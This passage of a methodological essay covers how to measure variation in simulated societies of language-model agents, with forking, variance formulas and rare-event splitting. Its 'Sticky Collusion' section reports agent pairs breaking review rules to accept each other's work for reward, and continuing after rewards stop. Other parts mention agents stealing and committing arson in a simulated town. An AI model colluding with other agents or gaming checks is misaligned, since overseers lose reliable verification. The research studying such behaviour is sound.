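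Five worlds would not have been enough to find the recurring pairs. In random sets of five drawn from the ten worlds, about 11.4 pairs recurred in three or more worlds, compared with 7.3 expected from sociability. Chance would produce a difference that large about 17% of the time. The result also does not extend to every society. In ten worlds that ran on Llama 4 Scout instead of Qwen, no pair recurred in four or more. Three other sets of personas also showed no excess of recurring pairs, though each was run in only five worlds.

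The Llama worlds also show that a result from a single history can mislead. In the Qwen worlds, two agents who both expressed similar and unusually strong emotions during their first contact became a lasting pair at 1.29 times the normal rate. In the Llama worlds, the average over ten runs was 1.04 times the normal rate, with a standard error of 0.06. The first of those runs gave 1.39, which on its own looked like a clear confirmation of the Qwen result.

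These results show how much worlds with the same start varied in total, but not how much of that variation arose at each stage. Alisch and colleagues tested the agents they had saved from these worlds, but didn't fork the worlds. Running two continuations from each checkpoint would show whether friendships become fixed in the first few hours or can still change for days.

### A billion agents, and twelve

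Runs differed least in the largest simulation. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform called Light Society and uses it to simulate how opinions spread through a network. The best-connected fifth of the agents are influencers. In each round, 1% of the influencers talk to their neighbours, who may agree with a statement, disagree with it or stay neutral.

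In each of five runs, a billion agents discussed the claim that the Earth is flat. Over 100 rounds, the number of agents holding each opinion had a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.006% of the average. Nobody can call a language model often enough to simulate a billion agents, so a small neural network, trained on examples of the model's behaviour, made all the decisions. In five further runs with a million agents, a language model handled half of the conversations. The standard deviation then peaked at 0.14% to 0.34% of the average, depending on the opinion.

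Guan and colleagues conclude that the society is robust to the noise that live model calls add. But most of the increase in spread may come from the smaller network. If *N* agents chose their opinions independently and a third of them held a given opinion, the standard deviation of the number holding it would be √(2/*N*) times the average. That is 0.0045% for a billion agents and 0.14% for a million. Both figures are close to the measured ones, although there is no reason to expect an exact match. The smaller network alone would multiply the spread by about 32, and the measured spread grew by a factor of between 38 and 56.

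The tiny spread is therefore roughly what averaging over so many agents produces, as long as most of them influence only a small part of the network. It is weak evidence about any one agent, or about a society in which everyone sees the same signal, like the download counts in the music experiment. The six fishers all look at one stock and hear the same quarrel, so their responses to it don't average out.

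*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an older experiment with twelve agents, had the opposite result. The agents played a game in which one player gives up some of its resources and the other receives twice that amount. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the next generation. The researchers ran all ten generations five times for each of three models.

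With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, cooperation grew in three of the five runs and failed in two. The average donation in the first generation was 50%, 53% and 54% in the runs where cooperation grew, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold of early generosity below which cooperation fails, and describe the pattern as sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

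The five runs suggest that *R* was already high after one generation, but they are weak evidence. If early donations had no bearing on the outcome, the two lowest would still belong to the two failures one time in ten, and the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. A direct test would be to save each society after its first generation and run the other nine generations ten times from each save. If the threshold is real, nearly all forks of the 44% society should fail and nearly all forks of the 54% society should succeed. A full run cost $10.21, so all fifty forks would have cost less than $500.

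Forking would not show why cooperation grew. Generous strategies may have survived because they earned more, or new agents may have written more generous strategies than the ones they read. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out the second explanation, so *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to a similar design.

### When eight agents count as one

Zheng and colleagues argue that fifty agents in one world are a sample of one, so counting agents would not make up for having few histories. They also present SocCogEval, a test that shows how conversation changes agents.

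Each run has eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B-FP8, with the same system prompt. The agents have to divide a budget. Half receive a private document that favours one set of priorities, and the other half receive a private document that favours another. They then talk for 30 rounds in pairs that received the same document. Before and after, they fill in a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five personality scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

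Absolute changes can't cancel out, so an agent that answers at random will show some drift even if nothing has happened to it. The researchers therefore ran the same agents and documents without any conversation. They also ran a solo version, in which each agent made as many model calls as in the conversations but wrote only for itself. They did all this with two budgets.

| Average drift | Runs per budget | Community grant | Workforce budget |
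|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation raised drift by 0.917 with one budget and 0.912 with the other, or about 0.18 points per personality score. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0008 and 0.0039). The effect persisted when the researchers repeated the personality test at temperature zero, where agents that had not talked gave identical answers both times. Averaged over the two budgets, the effect was also positive in five other models, though these had only three runs per condition.

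An agent's history affects its answers even on unrelated subjects, so an agent from day 80 is not interchangeable with a fresh copy. But the solo agents changed about three-quarters as much. Conversation added another 0.23 and 0.20, and both intervals include zero. Most of the drift may come from writing a lot, whether or not anyone replied.

Drift is also not the same thing as dependence. Eight agents could all change a great deal, each in its own way, and remain independent. What matters for counting them is whether agents in the same run resemble one another more than agents in different runs do. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this, and it works like *R* with runs in place of histories. If each run has *m* agents, treating them as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of

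1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Zheng and colleagues' measurements don't show that conversation made the agents' drift more alike. The highest factor they report, 1.91, would mean that 40 agents carry as much information as 21, but it comes from agents who never talked to each other. For the agents who did talk, the factors were 1.00 and 1.24. All these estimates are very noisy because each condition had only five to eight runs, and a correlation over the whole run could miss a resemblance within the two groups of four.

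The advice to count runs is still right, for the same reason that the sample size at a single checkpoint is the number of forks, not fishers. Zheng and colleagues use the average over all agents as their estimate but compute its uncertainty from the differences between runs. This method loses some precision if *ρ* is zero, but if *ρ* is 0.5, six fishers provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

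Forks add another level of grouping, because they share a history just as fishers share a village. A researcher who wants to know how villages of this kind usually end has only as many independent observations as histories, however many forks each history has.

### How many histories and how many forks?

Suppose the researcher can afford about 2,000 village-days and wants to estimate the average stock on day 100 over all histories that could follow from day 1. As in the earlier example, *B* and *W* are both 100. Write the outcome of fork *j* of history *h* as

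*Y*ₕⱼ = *μ* + *a*ₕ + *e*ₕⱼ,

where *μ* is the average the researcher wants, *a*ₕ is the good or bad fortune of history *h* up to day 80, with variance *B*, and *e*ₕⱼ is the luck of one fork after day 80, with variance *W*.

The average of *n* forks from one history is *μ* + *a*ₕ plus the average of *n* values of *e*. Its variance is *B* + *W*/*n*, because more forks average out the later luck but leave *a*ₕ untouched. Averaging over *H* independent histories divides the whole by *H*:

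variance of the estimate = *B*/*H* + *W*/(*Hn*).

One history with 96 forks takes 80 + 96 × 20 = 2,000 village-days. The variance of the estimated average is 100/1 + 100/96 ≈ 101, so the standard error is about 10. A researcher who treats the 96 forks as independent villages would calculate a standard error of 10/√96 ≈ 1, but that is the error in estimating the average for this one history.

| Histories | Forks from each | Village-days | Standard error |
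|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 2,000 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 21 | 2,000 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 2 | 1,920 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1 (a full run) | 2,000 | 3.2 |

Sixteen histories with two forks each do best, but they hardly improve on twenty ordinary runs without forks. Forking saves very little compute for this question, even though each additional outcome takes only a fifth of the compute.

The best number of forks depends on the cost of a history and on *R*. For a checkpoint on day *c* of a run that lasts *L* days, a history with *n* forks costs *c* + *n*(*L* − *c*) village-days. Multiplying this by *B* + *W*/*n* and finding the *n* that makes the product smallest gives

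*n* = √( *c*/(*L* − *c*) × *W*/*B* ).

On day 80 the best number of forks per history is √(4 × 1) = 2. If *R* were 0.1, *W*/*B* would be 9 and the best number would be six. If *R* were 0.9, a second fork from the same history would be a waste, because it would end almost exactly like the first.

The histories also have to be a fair sample. If the researcher forks only villages that still have fish on day 80, the average applies only to villages that survive that long.

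### The shared history cancels when measuring an effect

Forking is much more useful for measuring what an intervention does. Suppose the researcher puts up the harbour board in half of the forks from each history. A treated fork then ends with

*Y*ₕⱼ = *μ* + *a*ₕ + *τ* + *b*ₕ + *e*ₕⱼ,

where *τ* is the average effect of the board over all histories and *b*ₕ is how much the effect in history *h* differs from that average. Let *V* be the variance of *b*ₕ. If the board does more for villages with a bitter past than for friendly ones, *V* is large.

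Subtracting the average of a history's *n* control forks from the average of its *n* treated forks removes both *μ* and *a*ₕ. What remains is *τ* + *b*ₕ and the luck of two sets of forks, each with variance *W*/*n*. Over *H* histories,

variance of the estimated effect = (*V* + 2*W*/*n*) / *H*.

The variance between histories, *B*, no longer affects the precision of the estimate, even if some villages reach day 80 with three times as many fish as others.

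Suppose *V* is 25, so the board's effect has a standard deviation of 5 between histories. Twelve histories with two forks per arm take 12 × (80 + 4 × 20) = 1,920 village-days. The variance is (25 + 100)/12 ≈ 10.4, and the standard error is 3.2.

Without forks, the same budget pays for twenty separate runs, ten of which get the board on day 81. Each outcome then has a variance of about *B* + *W* = 200, and nothing cancels:

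200/10 + 200/10 = 40,

which gives a standard error of about 6.3. (It would be 6.5 if the variation in the board's effect simply added to the variance of the treated runs.) To reach 3.2 with separate runs, the researcher would need about 77 of them, or 7,700 village-days.

Two forks per arm isn't quite the best choice here. The same calculation as before gives

*n* = √( *c*/(*L* − *c*) × *W*/*V* ) = √(4 × 4) = 4.

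Eight histories with four forks per arm also take 1,920 village-days and give a standard error of 3.1. The gain is so small that many researchers would prefer twelve histories, which give a better estimate of how much the effect varies.

That variation determines how well a result from one village generalizes to others. One history with 48 forks per arm would measure the board's effect in that village with a standard error of √(200/48) ≈ 2.0, better than any of the other designs. As an estimate of the average effect over all villages, its standard error is √(25 + 200/48) ≈ 5.4. If *V* were zero, the two standard errors would be the same and a single history would be enough. But forks from one history can't show whether *V* is zero, however many there are. That takes at least two histories, and a useful estimate of *V* takes many more.

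With twelve histories, the researcher should calculate the interval from twelve differences, one per history. Twelve values give only a rough estimate of their spread, so the 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 1.96. An estimated effect of 7 would then have an interval from just below 0 to about 14. The interval from 50 forks per arm at a single checkpoint is narrower, from 3 to 11, but it doesn't support a claim about villages in general.

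## What can forks show about long-run dispositions?

A disposition is how likely an agent or society is to behave in a given way under stated conditions. "Villages like this one rarely empty the sea" is a claim about a disposition. If the fishers keep their promises in 48 of 50 control forks from day 80, the researcher has good evidence about twenty days in the life of one saved village. To conclude anything about how such villages behave in the long run, they need four premises:

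1. The forks are a fair sample of what could follow from the saved state.
2. The saved state is typical of the states that such villages reach.
3. The village goes on behaving after the forks end as it did while they ran.
4. The conditions in the simulation match the ones that the claim is about.

Researchers can satisfy the sampling premise by using a complete checkpoint, a new seed for each fork, the live run's temperature, and a model that its provider hasn't changed since the checkpoint. The other three premises can still fail.

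### A checkpoint chosen in hindsight

Suppose Tomas broke the village's catch agreement on day 88 of the live run. The researcher goes back to the day-80 checkpoint and runs 50 control forks, and somebody breaks the agreement in ten of them. This 20% is the chance of a betrayal from that state. The chance for villages in general is a sum over all the states *s* that a village could be in on day 80:

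P(betrayal) = Σₛ P(*s*) × P(betrayal | *s*).

Suppose 5% of villages are in such a state on day 80, and a betrayal follows in 20% of their forks. They contribute 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to the overall betrayal rate. If the other 95% are calmer and a betrayal follows in 2% of their forks, they contribute another 1.9 points. The overall rate is then 2.9%, far below 20%, and about two-thirds of betrayals happen in villages that looked calm on day 80.

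Forking more villages doesn't solve the problem if the researcher picks them because they ended badly. In this example, about a third of the villages with a betrayal were tense on day 80, compared with 5% of all villages. Forks from the villages with a betrayal would therefore give a betrayal rate of about 8%, almost three times the true rate.

The researcher can avoid this by fixing the day of the checkpoint in advance and forking a random sample of villages. If tense villages are too rare to study that way, the researcher can fork extra ones and weight the results from each group by how often that group occurs. This requires a definition of "tense", since no exact state is likely to occur twice. For example, a village might count as tense if its stock is below 30 and it has an unsettled accusation. The researcher should fork several villages that fit the definition, because some may be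 much more dangerous than others. A state with edited memories may never occur naturally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a state off-support when the agents have forgotten a theft but the fish are still missing, and such a state would add nothing to the weighted sum.

### Forking towards a rare collapse

A village might empty its sea in only one run out of 1,000, but such rare outcomes still matter for systems in wide use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity once the public uses a model on a large scale.

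Running complete villages is an inefficient way to measure so small a chance. With *n* independent runs and a true probability *p*, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by *p*) is

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

For *p* = 0.001 and 300 runs, the relative standard error is about 180%. In about three out of four such sets of runs, none of the 300 villages collapses, so the estimate is zero.

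Multilevel splitting, a method that *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces back to the 1950s, forks the runs that come closer to the rare outcome. In the village it could go like this:

1. Start 100 villages from day 1, and run each until its stock falls below 40 or it reaches day 100. Suppose ten fall below 40.
2. Save each of the ten on the evening its stock falls below 40. Start ten forks from each, with new seeds, and run them until the stock falls below 20 or day 100 arrives. Suppose ten of these 100 forks fall below 20.
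3. Fork those ten in the same way, and count how many empty the sea by day 100. Suppose ten do.

The estimated chance of an empty sea is

P(below 40) × P(below 20 | below 40) × P(empty | below 20) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The forks in the last stage start from very unusual villages, but multiplying by the earlier probabilities corrects for that, as multiplying by 5% did for the tense villages.

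With 100 partial runs per stage, each stage has a relative variance of 0.9 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.09. Under ideal assumptions the three variances roughly add, so the relative error of the result is √0.27, or about 52%. Reaching the same precision with complete runs would take about 3,700 villages, each run from start to finish. The 300 partial runs also take less compute than 300 complete ones, because most of them start partway through.

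In the ideal case, all villages that fall below 40 have the same chance of falling below 20. Suppose instead that one in ten of them is quarrelling, and that only quarrelling villages fall below 20. About 35% of the time, none of the ten saved villages will be quarrelling, and the estimate will be zero. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, a property that *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) discusses, but that is little help to a researcher who can run the procedure only once.

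The researcher also has to choose the number of forks. As *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) explains, too few forks leave the estimate noisy, and too many make the number of runs grow exponentially. If every village that crossed a level got twenty forks instead of ten, the number of runs would double at each stage.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes choosing the levels as another practical difficulty. The adaptive version in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) sets them as the simulation proceeds. It repeatedly drops the runs that have come least close to the outcome and replaces them with copies of the others. If the researcher keeps 100 villages and replaces ten each round, every round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.9, so an outcome with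 probability 0.001 takes about 66 rounds.

The fish stock is a convenient measure of how close a village is to collapse, but there is no similar measure for betrayal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why a good measure is hard to find. The ideal score for a state is the probability that the event will follow from it, but at the start of a run, that probability is what the researcher is trying to estimate. Training a program to predict the score is also difficult, because 1,000 ordinary runs contain, on average, only one example of a one-in-1,000 event.

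Recent work applies these ideas to single models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) allocates more samples to informative partial responses to one prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts splitting to a model's internal activations, because text is discrete and hard to change by small amounts. A society may be an easier case, since the researcher can split it at any daily checkpoint, and some of its outcomes, like the stock, are already numbers.

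### Twenty quiet days

Suppose that none of 50 control forks collapses between day 81 and day 100. The usual upper 95% bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which 50 forks without a collapse would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.06.

If the risk stayed at 6% for every 20 days, the chance of a collapse within 200 days would be

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Fifty quiet forks therefore can't rule out that the village is almost as likely as not to collapse within 200 days.

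To bring the 200-day bound down to 5%, the researcher would need about 585 forks of 20 days or 59 forks of 200 days, all without a collapse. Both options take nearly 12,000 village-days. The long forks are the better choice, because the calculation for the short ones assumes a constant risk, and forks that stop on day 100 can't test that assumption.

Two villages can even behave identically in 20-day forks and still turn out differently later. Suppose they are the same on day 80 except for one line of code. In both, the fishers have just agreed to catch at most two fish a day each, and the program puts this agreement at the top of every prompt. One village's program keeps it there permanently, but the other's removes it after day 110, by which time a 20-day fork from day 80 has already ended.

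From day 81 to day 100, the two villages follow the same rules. With the same seeds and deterministic serving, their forks would match word for word. Suppose the risk of collapse per 20 days is 1% with the agreement in the prompt and 40% without it. By day 280, the first village has about a 10% chance of having collapsed, and the second about 99%.

No number of 20-day forks would reveal this difference. Reading the code would, but slow changes don't always come from an explicit rule. For example, prompts may grow longer as memories accumulate, and an agent may become a little less patient with each broken promise.

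### The nearest experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that forks a cooperating society of language-model agents and follows the forks for a long time. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have platforms that can branch a simulation, but they used them to study other questions. *CivWorldBench* (2026) continues saved simulations of rival civilizations in four ways: unchanged, unchanged a second time, with a real edit, and with a placebo edit. The design is careful, but it is meant to test how well language models predict the effects of an edit.

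*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest, though it studies pairs of agents instead of a society. In each episode, both agents check a piece of code and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the log is at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Accepting usually earns more, because an agent gets 10 points whenever its verdict on the partner's work is correct. Cahyono counts an episode as collusion if both agents accept.

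The program saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted for the second time. It then continued each history under different conditions, usually for five episodes. There were 15 histories for each of three models. After a notice that rewards had stopped, the pairs still colluded in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Pairs that had never received rewards didn't collude at all, and neither did pairs whose memories the program wiped when the rewards stopped.

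This is good evidence that collusion can outlast the incentive that produced it, at least for a few episodes. However, Cahyono used only saved histories from pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and acknowledges that slower pairs may give up collusion more easily.

A small pilot followed five GPT-6-Luna pairs for ten episodes after the reward stopped without notice, and varied how much the agents could remember.

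| What the agents remember | Pairs colluding in episode 1 | Episodes 1 to 5 | Episodes 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 of 5 | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| The last five episodes | 3 of 5 | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The two groups looked almost the same after one episode. Collusion then disappeared in the short-memory group as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, much as the village with the expiring agreement would change after day 110. Collusion showed no sign of fading in the full-memory group, although five pairs are too few to detect a slow decline.

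### When a society forgets its start

Some systems eventually behave the same way whatever state they start in. A researcher can therefore fork such a system from any saved state and see its long-run behaviour, provided the forks run long enough. Other systems can enter a state they never leave, such as a sea with no fish left to breed.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a village is either at peace or quarrelling. Each day, a peaceful village starts a quarrel with probability *a*, and a quarrelling one makes peace with probability *b*. If *q*₀ is the initial chance of peace, the chance after *t* days is

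*q*ₜ = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵗ × (*q*₀ − *b*/(*a* + *b*)).

Only the second term depends on the start. It shrinks every day if *a* and *b* are both small but above zero. If *b* is zero, quarrels are permanent and every village eventually has one. The table uses *a* = 0.2%, and *b* = 0.8% in the cases where quarrels can end.

| Days after the checkpoint | At peace on day 80, quarrels can end | Quarrelling on day 80, quarrels can end | At peace on day 80, quarrels are permanent |
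|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% at peace | 15% | 96% |
| 200 | 83% | 69% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 14% |

Forks of 20 days are too short to show whether quarrels are permanent, because few quarrels have started by then and even fewer have had time to end. They also make the saved state look more important than it is, since the values in the first two columns eventually match.

To test whether a real society forgets its start, the researcher can fork it from very different states, such as a friendly village with a sea full of fish and a bitter one with few fish left, and run the forks long enough to see whether their outcomes converge. A society is more likely to forget if its agents have limited memories and its environment recovers. If the agents keep everything in memory, as GPT-6-Luna did in Cahyono's full-memory runs, the start may never lose its influence. That influence can also last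 when memory is limited, because agents can preserve an old promise by repeating it to one another.

People sometimes lose a habit quickly when their situation changes. In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) had participants play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each gains by defecting. Some games were likely to continue for many rounds, and others were likely to end soon. Participants typically cooperated in the long games and defected in the short ones, whichever came first. When they switched from long games to short ones, some extra cooperation carried over, but only into the early short games.

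*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example of states with no way out. Ten agents live in a simulated town for 15 days. They die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them, and a new agent can join only if they vote to approve it. Four towns each ran on a different model, and a fifth ran on a mixture. Every agent survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, three survived in the mixed town, and none survived in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns. No town gained a new agent, although the mixed town approved one, wrote it a welcome letter and prepared for its arrival.

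The GPT-5-mini town died out with hardly any crime. A researcher who forked it in the first days and counted thefts, assaults and arson would have judged it about as safe as the Claude town, which had no crime.

### Matching starts and different endings

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether agent societies develop as groups of people do. Its benchmark, SILICA, includes a public-goods game in which four agents each receive 20 points a round and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point contributed pays 0.4 points to every agent, so it returns 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. People usually contribute about half their points at first and much less by round ten.

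In August 2026, Bin Tareaf ran the game 30 times with each of eleven models and counted a result as a match if it was within 10 percentage points of the human figure, allowing for sampling error. Eight models matched people in round one, but none did in round ten.

| Average contribution | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
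| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| A simple program that contributes if others do | 48% | 7% |

The eight models that started out similar to people contributed between 40% and 57% in round one, and between 48% and 99% in round ten. Their similarity to people in round one therefore revealed little about what they would do in round ten. Seven of the eleven models contributed more in round ten than in round one, and only one contributed less. The simple program at the bottom of the table came much closer to matching the decline in human contributions.

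Bin Tareaf used open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may behave differently. In two other experiments, models' cooperation did resemble people's late in the game. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), one model reproduced the early fall in human cooperation and its later levelling off, although individual agents did not behave like people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Llama was far more cooperative than people for most of the game against a fixed opponent but ended close to the human rate.

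An early trend can also suggest a worse outcome than the one that follows. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. At first, players defected earlier and earlier in each game. Researchers who had seen this in shorter experiments had predicted that cooperation would eventually disappear. In this longer experiment, the decline largely stopped after about seven days, so stopping on day five would have supported the wrong prediction. About 40% of players kept cooperating as long as their partners did, even though this lowered their earnings.

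Akkil and colleagues are more optimistic about predicting outcomes from early signs. They report that their towns diverged within the first week and that the outcomes were essentially fixed by then. But each town ran on a different model or mixture, so the early differences may only reflect differences between the models. They don't show that a Gemini town's first week predicts how it will end compared with other Gemini towns. Extending an early trend can also mislead, since the mixed town's crime count rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers could test early prediction by running several towns on one model and forking each after a week.

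### The same village under other conditions

All forks from one checkpoint have the same instructions, companions and rules unless the researcher changes them, so they can't show how much the result depends on choices the researcher never thought to vary.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reworded an agent's persona description while trying to keep its strategy the same. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of moves with a plain description, but only 23.0% with a more elaborate one. Against four fixed opponents, such as one that always cooperates, the same rewording changed cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect was therefore much larger when two agents played each other. It was also larger in that setting for two of the other three models, but smaller for DeepSeek.

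Bin Tareaf presented the same information in a different form in 71 comparisons, and behaviour changed significantly in only eight. In one of those eight, swapping the order of the two possible actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Forking a village 1,000 times would not reveal this sensitivity to presentation. The researcher would have to build new villages with different wording and run them from day 1.

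An agent's behaviour also depends on its companions. In Akkil and colleagues' all-Grok town, 4.6% of the agents' actions broke the rules on violence, theft and arson, compared with 0.4% for the Grok agents in the mixed town. Each figure comes from one reported run, and the all-Grok town lasted only four days, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, forks of an all-Grok town would have been a poor guide to how Grok agents behave among other models.

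If the claim is about people, another problem is that the same rule can have opposite effects on people and models. Letting group members punish one another raises contributions in human experiments, but in Bin Tareaf's experiments it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where he could make the comparison. A harbour board that protects the stock in every fork might harm it in a real harbour.

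Extrapolating to more cases of the same kind is easier than extrapolating to new conditions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small set of test questions to predict how often a model will misbehave when it receives many more, but doesn't study what happens if the kind of question changes. Such a change can make a large difference. In Cahyono's pilot, where GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, the notice that rewards had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the code tasks. The database figure comes from only five histories, but the code-checking forks gave no reason to expect it.
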